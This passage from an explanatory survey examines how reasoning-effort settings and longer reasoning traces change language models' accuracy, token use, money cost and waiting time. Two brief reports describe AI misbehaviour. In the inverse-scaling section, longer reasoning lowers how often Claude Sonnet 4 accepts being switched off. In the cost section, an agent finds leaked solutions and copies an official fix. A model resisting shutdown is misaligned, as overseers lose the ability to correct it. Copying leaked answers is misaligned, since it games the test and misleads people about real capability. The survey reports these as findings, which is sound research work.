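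*The Effort Paradox*, an essay by FutureSearch, drew the stronger conclusion that three of four leading models had "equal or worse scores while costing significantly more" at higher effort (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *Effort is not a difficulty setting*). The essay argues that this is because the tasks depend more on finding information than on depth of reasoning. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that a longer trace cannot supply a missing fact. But effort can also change how many searches an agent makes, so a low score at high effort doesn't by itself show whether search or reasoning limited the agent.

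Saxton also ran a small test of a mid-tier model on a programming task and a set of mathematics problems, with three runs of each at each of three effort levels. All 18 runs earned full marks, so, as Saxton acknowledges, the test can't show where higher effort helps.

### A larger gain with a larger token limit

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) reports a much larger difference on tasks in which an agent must discover how a hidden system works, such as finding a fault in an electrical circuit or identifying the steps of a chemical reaction. The agent chooses experiments within a fixed allowance, reads the results and gives a final answer, which a program checks against the correct one.

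DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 difficult episodes at its default effort and 57 at maximum effort. An idealised solver, programmed to track every explanation consistent with the evidence, solved 79. The gain of 25 episodes from default to maximum effort is about four times the standard error, even if we treat the two sets of runs as separate samples, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

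But the two conditions also had different token limits. The model could write at most 16,384 tokens per call at default effort and 393,216 at maximum effort, 24 times as many. Across Lorup's difficult episodes at default effort, the reasoning reached the limit on 27% of decisions. When that happened, the system asked the model again. Episodes that ended on such a repeated turn succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 69% for the others.

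If the model had solved 69% of all 84 episodes at default effort, the total would have been 58, almost exactly the number it solved at maximum effort. The higher token limit alone could therefore explain the whole gain. This calculation probably overstates the limit's effect, because harder episodes need longer reasoning, and the model would have solved a smaller share of them even without the limit. Lorup likewise attributes much of the difficulty to the token budget. Running default effort with the larger limit would separate the effect of the effort setting from the effect of letting the model finish.

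## Experiments that cut short, extend or distract the reasoning

Raising the effort setting changes several things at once, including how a model plans, when it stops and how often it hits a token limit. To separate these effects, some researchers cut the reasoning trace off early, extend it past the point where the model would have stopped, or put misleading material in the prompt.

Comparing a model's ordinary long and short traces is easier than running an experiment, but it mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty, because hard questions draw long traces. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, and 10,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 40% right. The short traces look much better, yet cutting the long ones to 2,000 tokens might reduce accuracy on the hard questions from 40% to 10%.

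Comparing several traces of the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that length itself affects accuracy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model answer AIME 2024 problems repeatedly until every trace was below a length limit. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that short traces tend to come from runs that were on the right track from the start, and long ones from runs that made a mistake and backtracked. On the algebra problem, a run that immediately checks the roots finishes quickly. A run that first adds up all four roots and then notices something wrong writes more and may still fail, but stopping it sooner would not have made its answer correct.

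An intervention avoids this problem because the researcher, and not the course of the run, decides how long the reasoning will be.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues called their intervention "budget forcing". To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the trace, much as a token budget does. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and appends the word "Wait". In one of their examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

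The model, s1-32B, learned to reason from only 1,000 worked examples. Appending "Wait" raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more of the 30 problems. The gain had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker that ends its reasoning too often could send the model into a loop. On GPQA Diamond, inserting "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" twice raised the score from 57.6% to 59.6%, or four more questions, whichever word was used. Blocking the marker without adding a word lowered the score to 55.1%.

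Later tests have mostly found that cutting reasoning short lowers scores, but that extending it does not reliably raise them. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that every model it tested scored lower as the token limit tightened, including models that had never been trained on long traces, because the models answered more problems prematurely. Scores that rise with the token limit can therefore be entirely the result of cutting reasoning short at the lower limits. Appending "Wait" to extend the reasoning gave inconsistent results and a lot of repetition. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) attributes the poor results of longer solutions mainly to models' failed attempts to revise their own work.

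Extending the reasoning has also lowered accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy that they measured on GSM-8K across all three of their small models, which were trained on R1's traces, and all three of their sets of mathematics problems. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing similar models to continue lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens but reduced accuracy, often because the added text overwrote useful partial work.

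*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, November 2026) tested both kinds of forcing on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, 96% of the model's GPQA responses were cut off before giving an answer and scored zero. Forcing an answer at the limit raised accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on AIME. Guesses account for part of the GPQA gain. Each question has four options, so random guesses on those 96% of responses would add 24 points. Guesses almost never succeed on AIME, where the gain was much smaller.

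To test the effect of extending the reasoning, Zavidnyi and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on mathematics problems, capping each training response at 4,000 tokens. They then removed the end marker and final answer from the copy's output, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, within a limit of 64,000 tokens. The copy wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

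The original model's AIME accuracy, by contrast, rose from 9% with a limit of 8,000 tokens to 79% with 64,000. With the higher limit, the copy trained under a cap wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average and scored 30 points below the original. Moonshot AI had noticed a similar drawback of fixed budgets while developing Kimi K2.5. Training under a cap seems to change how a model reasons as well as when it stops, and adding "Wait" does not undo that change.

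These results are weak evidence against effort settings, because developers train models to follow those settings. The extension tests also used small models, with at most a few tens of billions of parameters.

### Cutting one trace at many points

Budget-forcing experiments usually compare average scores at several reasoning limits. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, instead followed individual traces. Their method, step-wise truncation probing, divides a complete trace at blank lines into steps of roughly 256 tokens. They end the trace after each step and have the model write 16 answers. The share of correct answers estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly from the reasoning up to that point.

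The best point is the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. Guan and colleagues then calculate the share of tokens that come after it and the accuracy lost between it and the end. Suppose a trace on the algebra problem has six equal steps, and the number of correct answers out of 16 after each step is 0, 2, 12, 16, 16 and 14. The best point is the end of step four, so a third of the tokens come after it, and the accuracy lost is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

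Forced answers are a reasonable guide to what a trace contains. At the end of the complete traces, they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the models' own final answers. In a separate experiment in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) replaced partial traces with reasoning about a different question. The accuracy of forced answers fell by about 18 points, so the answers had depended on reasoning about the question at hand.

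Guan and colleagues applied their method to six open-weight models and 963 questions, with 16 traces from each model on each question. The questions came from AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, many easier than AIME's.

| Model | Tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost, all benchmarks | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
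| gpt-oss-20b | 41.1% | 7.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 13.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 25.6 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.8% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.6% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 17.0 | 12.4 |

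The last five columns are in percentage points. On average, nearly two thirds of the tokens came after the best point, but the later steps of a trace usually left the share of correct answers unchanged. MATH-500 had the largest share of tokens after the best point, at 79%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while GPQA had a share of 61% and its accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

The accuracy losses are probably too high, because the best point is the maximum of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option question at each of 20 cuts, so its true accuracy is always 25%. With 16 answers per cut, the highest share of correct answers among the 20 cuts would average about 46%, an apparent loss of 21 points from a trace that did no harm. In Guan and colleagues' own check, the average loss fell from 11.1 points with four answers per cut to 9.0 with all 16, so still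 more answers would probably lower it further. There is much less room for this error on MATH-500, where the models answer nearly everything correctly, than on GPQA.

They also calculated the accuracy the models could have reached with one token limit per question, shared by all 16 traces and chosen with hindsight. It was about 76%, roughly 4 points above the 72.3% for complete traces. This figure is less affected by noise because each estimate behind it rests on 256 answers instead of 16. However, a shared limit cannot capture losses that occur at different points in different traces. Between two traces of the same question by the same model, the share of tokens after the best point differed by 20 percentage points on average.

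### Correct answers that do not survive

Reasoning past the best point can waste tokens or ruin an answer. To distinguish these cases, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, look for the earliest point at which a model that is stopped and made to answer gets the answer right. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. On the algebra problem, a model that finds the correct root and then derives it again by another method is overthinking verbosely. The overthinking is harmful if the model finds the correct root but then counts all four and answers 0.

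Most of their tests used questions about images, but they also ran two models on text alone. The last column below adds the harmful cases to the correct final answers. This total is the score the models would have had if every trace had stopped at the first cut that gave a correct answer.

| Model and benchmark | Final answer correct | Harmful overthinking | Correct at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
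| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

No user could obtain the scores in the last column, because finding the first correct cut requires knowing the answer. The method also counts lucky guesses as correct, and Qwen3 had an average of about 125 chances to guess in each GPQA trace, one after each step. These guesses aren't independent, since neighbouring cuts usually produce the same answer, but even five independent guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time.

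Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in the tests with images, harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, while guessing should produce the opposite pattern. Blind guesses can't explain the AIME results either. But a model could still have narrowed the answer to two or three candidates and switched between them, in which case an early correct answer was never a settled conclusion.

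Another model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from the tests with images. Faulty logic and misread images were the main causes, and calculation errors were never the largest category for any model and benchmark. This does not seem to fit the simplest theoretical model, in which small slips accumulate steadily. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for two steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but harmful cases rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

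In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect by recording whether answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They used budget forcing to give R1-Distill-Qwen-32B token budgets from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 41.4% with 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

The rise is large, but the fall is only five of 198 questions. If the model had lost ten questions and gained five between those two budgets, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. On AIME, accuracy fell from 55.8% with 12,000 tokens to 54.9% with 16,000, or about half a problem out of 60.

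Zhou and colleagues report that on AIME, from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But their counts do not match their accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 61 flips from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of 18 problems out of 60. Accuracy should have fallen by 30 points, but they report that it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%. The counts are therefore poor evidence for a turning point at 7,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also read 80 of the right-to-wrong flips. In 54 of them the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it, so such reversals do happen, but the sample does not show how often they do.

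A check on whether budget forcing had caused the decline used 312 long traces that the model had written without it. Accuracy was again lower for longer traces, at 54.2% for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% for 12,000 to 16,000. But these traces came from different questions, and the same pattern would appear if harder questions led to longer traces.

### Two effort levels at the same length

A low-effort run might reach its answer sooner because its reasoning is more efficient, or just because it stops sooner. Carlon and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. For each question, they let a low- or medium-effort run finish and noted its length. They then cut a high-effort run off at that length and made the model answer from each trace.

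The lower effort setting scored higher in all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks and two lower settings), by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The comparison favours the lower setting, though, because the high-effort run was stopped at the point where the lower-effort run had finished, and was often still partway through its reasoning.

A separate check cut off both the lower-effort and high-effort runs at 512 tokens, and the lower setting led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of that lead came from questions that the lower-effort run had already finished and the high-effort run had not, which contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points. Where both were still reasoning, neither had a reliable advantage, so low-effort reasoning is not clearly better token for token. It reaches a conclusion sooner, which helps a user with a tight deadline. High effort can still be more accurate when it has time to finish.

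Finished lower-effort traces also led to confident errors more often than interrupted high-effort traces. The correct option had a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases for the finished traces, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% for the interrupted ones.

Carlon and colleagues also tested prompt instructions on Qwen3-14B. Stating a token limit shortened its traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Asking the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer worked better. With reasoning cut off at 512 tokens, this instruction raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. The model finished sooner, and accuracy on its unfinished traces also rose by 2.7 points. With a cutoff of 2,048 tokens, the benefit was no longer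 clear.

### Prompts that invite the model to go wrong

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on three kinds of task.

The simplest task is counting. The model reads that you have an apple and an orange, then one to five irrelevant passages, and finally the question of how many fruits you have. The passages are either mathematical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code. The answer is always 2. In the grade prediction task, the model estimates a student's grade from details of the student's life, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. In the logic puzzles, the model must work out from a list of clues who has which property, on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8.

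Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the forced condition, they told Claude and the open-weight models how many tokens to use, with phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In the natural condition, they said nothing about length, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The table shows the results for three of the models as their reasoning grew longer.

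| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Forced | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No severe fall |
| | Natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, code distractors | Forced | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No significant change |
| | Natural | Smaller fall | Rose with one distractor, noisy with more | Stable |
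| Grade prediction, no examples | Forced | Errors grew | No clear trend | Errors grew |
| | Natural | No clear trend | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles | Forced | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mostly noisy, but rose on the largest grids | Fell |
| | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The counting tasks need no chain of dependent steps, so there is no theoretical reason to expect longer reasoning to help, but it does give a model more opportunities to use the distractors. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to fit them into the calculation. Familiar wording could also mislead them. One prompt mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and applied its mathematics to a question whose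 answer is 1. o3 did better on such prompts when more distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the grade prediction task, hours of study was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the decline in accuracy. Users may therefore be able to avoid this problem by supplying a few such examples, without changing the effort setting.

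In a multiple-choice test, longer reasoning also reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off, from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed about the same for R1. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was genuine. Results on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy as reasoning got longer.

A reader of *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a post about the work on the LessWrong forum, objected that confusion could explain the results. A confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, in which case length does not cause the error. The objection is strong for the natural condition, which ranks responses by length, as Muennighoff and colleagues' sampling test did. It applies to R1's fall from 70% to 30% and to the consistent declines on the logic puzzles.

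It is much weaker for the forced condition, where each score averages all the responses to the same request. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks is therefore better evidence that longer reasoning did harm, and with 2,500 questions per task, a fall of 10 to 20 points is far too large to be chance. But telling a model to "ultrathink" about two pieces of fruit may suggest that the question contains a trick. The o3 results come closest to testing an ordinary effort setting, and o3's accuracy on the counting tasks did not fall at higher effort.

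The tasks are also artificial. Another reader wondered whether it was unnatural for a model to spend so many tokens on such a simple question. A model with a well-designed length penalty would normally stop almost at once. Gema and colleagues point out that real prompts often contain irrelevant material too, such as loosely related search results. But they designed the tasks to produce failures, so the results cannot show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. On four existing sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. One of these, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, so distraction alone doesn't always cause a decline.

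Inverse scaling has also appeared outside such purpose-built tasks. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that the accuracy of an audio model without reasoning training fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, results were erratic and longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1%, with traces of only 35 to 40 tokens. The decline in this case came from how the model had learned to reason, and better training removed it.

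Training may also have changed how current models handle the apple-and-orange question. All nine models that Gema and colleagues tested date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a retest on 2026 models. The code is public, so a retest could run the same questions at each effort level of a current model, without asking it to "ultrathink".

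## What higher effort costs in tokens, money and waiting time

Longer reasoning costs money even when it leaves the answer unchanged. For one call to a model, the bill is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + visible tokens).

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the prompt, any files and earlier messages. Companies charge several times as much per output token as per input token. On GPT-6 Astra, a million input tokens cost $10 and a million output tokens cost $50. Raising the effort setting changes the number of tokens but not these prices.

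### A single question

The programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* shows the effect of higher effort on one short request for a drawing in SVG, an image format written as code.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: output tokens | GPT-6 Astra: cost | GPT-5.6-terra: output tokens | GPT-5.6-terra: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,906 | 9.6 cents | 2,312 | 3.5 cents |
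| Medium | 2,560 | 12.8 cents | 2,302 | 3.5 cents |
| High | 3,671 | 18.4 cents | 2,486 | 3.7 cents |
| Xhigh | 6,766 | 33.9 cents | 9,776 | 14.7 cents |
| Max | 12,638 | 63.2 cents | 21,390 | 32.1 cents |

Astra's cost rose at every level, while terra's hardly changed until xhigh and then quadrupled. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. On Astra, the prompt was 16 tokens long and cost less than 0.02 cents, so output made up almost the whole cost.

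Most of that output is usually reasoning. In the benchmark runs that Wani and colleagues analysed, where a model answers each question in one call, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost. The share also grew with effort, for example from 76.7% at high to 85.5% at xhigh for GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond.

### Why agents pay twice

An agent's cost also depends on how many calls it makes, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the harness has to resend the task, the earlier commands and their results each time. Higher effort raises the cost because the model reasons more within each call and often makes more calls, each time processing a longer history.

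If an agent's first call has 5,000 input tokens and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before, 15 calls use 180,000 input tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls to 30 raises the total to 585,000, which is 3.25 times as many. If the harness also keeps reasoning traces in the history, the user pays for each trace once as output and again as input on every later call.

Sun and colleagues measured both effects on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so that the extra cost could not come from solving additional, harder tasks. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh:

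| Average per task | Low | Xhigh | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 | 1.9 times |
| Input cost | $0.17 | $0.60 | 3.5 times |
| Output cost, including reasoning | $0.10 | $0.64 | 6.4 times |
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 | 4.5 times |

Output cost per call rose from about 0.7 cents to 2.3 cents, so the model wrote roughly three times as much in each call. It also made almost twice as many calls. Input accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase. Part of the extra work went into finding leaked solutions. On the Open Library task, the xhigh run in which GPT-5.6-sol copied the official fix cost $1.00, compared with $0.19 for the run with reasoning off.

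Many companies reduce the cost of rereading through caching, which means they store the results of processing a text and charge less when the same text comes back. Anthropic charges $10 per million new input tokens on Claude Fable 5.1 but only $0.25 per million cached ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that the model's average cost per task, $3.76 at max effort, would have been about $5.16 at the previous cache price of $1 per million.

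Even with caching, input is usually the largest part of a coding agent's bill, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). In the DeepSWE runs that Sun and colleagues analysed, input made up 69% to 91% of the API cost and reasoning at most 15%. The 94.7% above is consistent with these figures because it comes from questions answered in a single call. The DeepSWE figures suggest that an agent's user can often save more by making fewer calls than by shortening the reasoning in each call.

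Very long histories can also cost more per token. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by 50% for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

### Higher cost on tasks that low effort already solves

The largest cost increase Sun and colleagues report is 42-fold, from a model's lowest effort level to its highest, on the tasks it solved at every level. Most of their other figures are much smaller. From low to xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench and 4.2-fold on DeepSWE, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose 3.0-fold and 5.2-fold.

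On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the highest effort level still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much as the lowest across all eight models, so leaked solutions do not fully explain the increase. These comparisons use only 10 to 20 tasks per model, and GPT-5.6-luna's 13.6-fold increase on DeepSWE is based on only four tasks.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a limit that a model doesn't reach on easy tasks. DeepSeek's own sweep of effort settings is consistent with this, since output grew by similar factors on AIME and on the much harder MathArena Apex problems.

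Some of the extra spending is useful, even on tasks counted as solved at every effort level. An agentic task counts as solved at every level if one run at each level passed, and an AIME problem counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts was correct. Suppose a model solves an agentic task 50% of the time at low effort and 95% of the time at xhigh. Both runs will pass about 48% of the time, and the extra cost will then look unnecessary, although xhigh nearly doubles the chance of success.

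### When switching reasoning off costs more

Switching reasoning off removes the charge for reasoning tokens, but an agent may then need more calls. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls with reasoning off as at low effort. Its input cost was 12 times as high (2.58 cents per task instead of 0.21), and its total cost was 4.6 times as high.

This doesn't happen with a single call, because there is no history to reread. In Willison's comparison, GPT-5.6-terra used 1,731 output tokens with reasoning off and 2,312 at low. It also doesn't happen on every agentic task, as the cheap run on the Open Library task shows. A user has to compare the cost of whole runs to find out whether "none" saves money.

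### The cost of waiting

An API bill leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues add it with this formula:

total cost = API cost + w × N / (3600 × r)

Here N is the number of output tokens, including reasoning, r is the model's speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, set to $33.54, the average across all US occupations. If an agent writes 60,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, the user waits ten minutes, which costs $5.59 at that wage.

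At 100 tokens per second, the formula effectively adds $93 to the price of every million output tokens. OpenAI charges $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra and $6 for GPT-5.6-luna, so waiting makes up most of the total cost for many models, especially cheap ones. For GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, about six minutes of waiting raised the average cost from $1.24 to $4.62. Across the main experiment's agent comparisons, waiting accounted for roughly 58% to 98% of the total cost.

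These shares assume that the user does nothing else during the run. If the user turns to other work and loses only a tenth of those six minutes, waiting costs $0.34 and the total is $1.58. In this example, waiting costs more than the API bill only if the user loses more than 37% of the time. For an agent that runs overnight, the cost of waiting may be close to zero.

Other factors raise the cost. The formula counts only the time the model spends writing, not queues, prompt processing or the time that tools take to run. Sun and colleagues also cite research showing that switching between tasks increases stress and makes people perform worse afterwards. Some users' time is also worth more than the average wage. US software developers, for example, earn $71.20 an hour on average.

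The wage used to price waiting time changes the total cost a lot, but it has less effect on the comparison between effort levels, because API cost and waiting time both tend to rise with effort. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol's API cost rose 4.2 times from low to xhigh, and its total cost including waiting rose 3.9 times.

Whether higher effort is worth its cost also depends on the cost of a wrong answer. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns varying dollar costs to errors and waiting time. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models generally did better than models without reasoning once an error cost more than $10, provided that a minute of waiting cost no more than $5. When waiting cost $10 a minute, an error had to cost more than $100.

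These results are for 2025 models and do not compare effort levels, but the same reasoning applies. If higher effort adds $5 to the cost of a task and raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, it pays for itself when a failure costs more than $250.

### Why list prices mislead

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of eight models on 12 kinds of task, including agentic ones. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. The first version, from March 2026, covered nine kinds of task, none of them agentic, and put the share at 22%.

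For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one AIME problem from that version, with visible answers of almost the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer therefore cost about 2.5 times as much, even though its output price was $3 per million tokens, compared with $14 for GPT-5.2. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs without reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

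Some of these reversals are due as much to the settings as to the models. In the first version, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off. The largest reversal was on MMLU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite its lower list price, but only Gemini had reasoning on. Between two models with reasoning on, the cost gap still reached 6.2 times.

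The 32% also depends on the researchers' definition of list price as the sum of the input and output prices. Gemini 3 Flash, at $3.50, counts as cheaper than Kimi K2.5, at $3.60, but a user would hardly expect a $0.10 difference to make it cost less in practice. The definition also gives input and output prices equal weight for every task, although input matters far more for agents than for single questions.

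### Costs that vary from run to run

Even for one model at one setting, the cost of an answer is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. For a typical problem, the longest trace was about 2.6 times as long as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while the ratio for the other two models never exceeded 2.9.

The 9.7 is the most extreme of 180 combinations of model and problem, so most users will see less variation. Much of the variation also averages out over many requests. The standard deviation was about 29% of the mean for a single problem, but it would be only about 3% for the total of 100 independent requests with similar average costs.

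A few expensive requests can make up much of a bill. When Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, the median cost was 10 cents, but the most expensive answer cost $1.99. The model solved all 30 problems at an average of 22 cents each, while GPT-5.6-terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents.

Asking a model to estimate its token use in advance helps only a little. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the predictions agents made before starting a task correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual use.

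### Running models on owned hardware

High effort may be cheaper for an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Wani and colleagues, whose employer sells servers, estimate that running a model this way costs 2 to 26 times less than buying the same tokens through a cloud service.

A system with eight NVIDIA B300 processors costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. Dividing the cost per second by the number of tokens the system produced per second gives $0.14 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, compared with $3.60 in the cloud.

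These savings require enough work to keep the system busy, as Wani and colleagues acknowledge. If it were busy only 10% of the time, this Qwen model would cost about $1.42 per million tokens, and the cloud service would cost about 2.5 times as much, rather than 26 times. Below about 4%, the cloud service would be cheaper. For Gemma 4 31B, where the cloud service is estimated to cost only twice as much, the system would have to be busy more than half the time to save money. Organisations can't run Claude or GPT-5.6 this way because the developers don't release the weights.

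### The most expensive settings today

At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, which includes long agentic tasks, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The median time for comparable models is 12.9 minutes. At the wage that Sun and colleagues use, 44.1 minutes of waiting would add $24.65 and almost double the cost.

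Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens during the evaluation and generated 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1. At list prices, the output would cost $11,000. The input would cost about $226,000 without caching, but only about $4,500 if every token qualified for Anthropic's 98% discount. The actual input cost must be between these two figures, because the model has to process each new piece of text once before that text can come from the cache.

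That analysis covers only max effort, but Artificial Analysis has tested the previous model, Fable 5.1, at all five levels. From low to max, its output grew from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Going from xhigh to max added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76 (38%). If the same ratio held for Fable 5.2, xhigh would cost about $19 per task. This is a rough guess because the index now contains different tasks. For the same reason, the two models' costs per task at max effort, $3.76 and $26.54, are not comparable.

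Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office-style tasks. The model took 25.7 minutes and cost $10.41 per task at high effort, compared with 36.2 minutes and $17.79 at max. According to the technology news site The Decoder, its work met 56% of the quality criteria at high effort and 58% at max.

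## Letting the model, a router or a rule choose the effort

Running every task at max effort wastes money on the easy ones, but at low effort the model fails more of the hard ones. Adaptive effort is any scheme that fits the amount of reasoning to the task. A scheme can choose the amount before the model starts, while it is reasoning, at each step of a solution or after a failed attempt. A later choice can use more information, but the model will have used more tokens by then.

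### Whether models already adjust to difficulty

Models write more on harder questions, even at a fixed effort setting. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared the reasoning tokens of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with the time people needed for the same questions, which included short sums, syllogisms and judgements about cause and effect. In all six tasks and at all three effort levels, the models tended to use more tokens on questions that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91. Some finer patterns also matched. Carrying a digit clearly slowed people when a sum was in numerals but not when it was in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts showed the same difference.

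The effort setting itself had little effect. On arithmetic, high-effort traces were about as long as low-effort ones. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its reasoning among questions.

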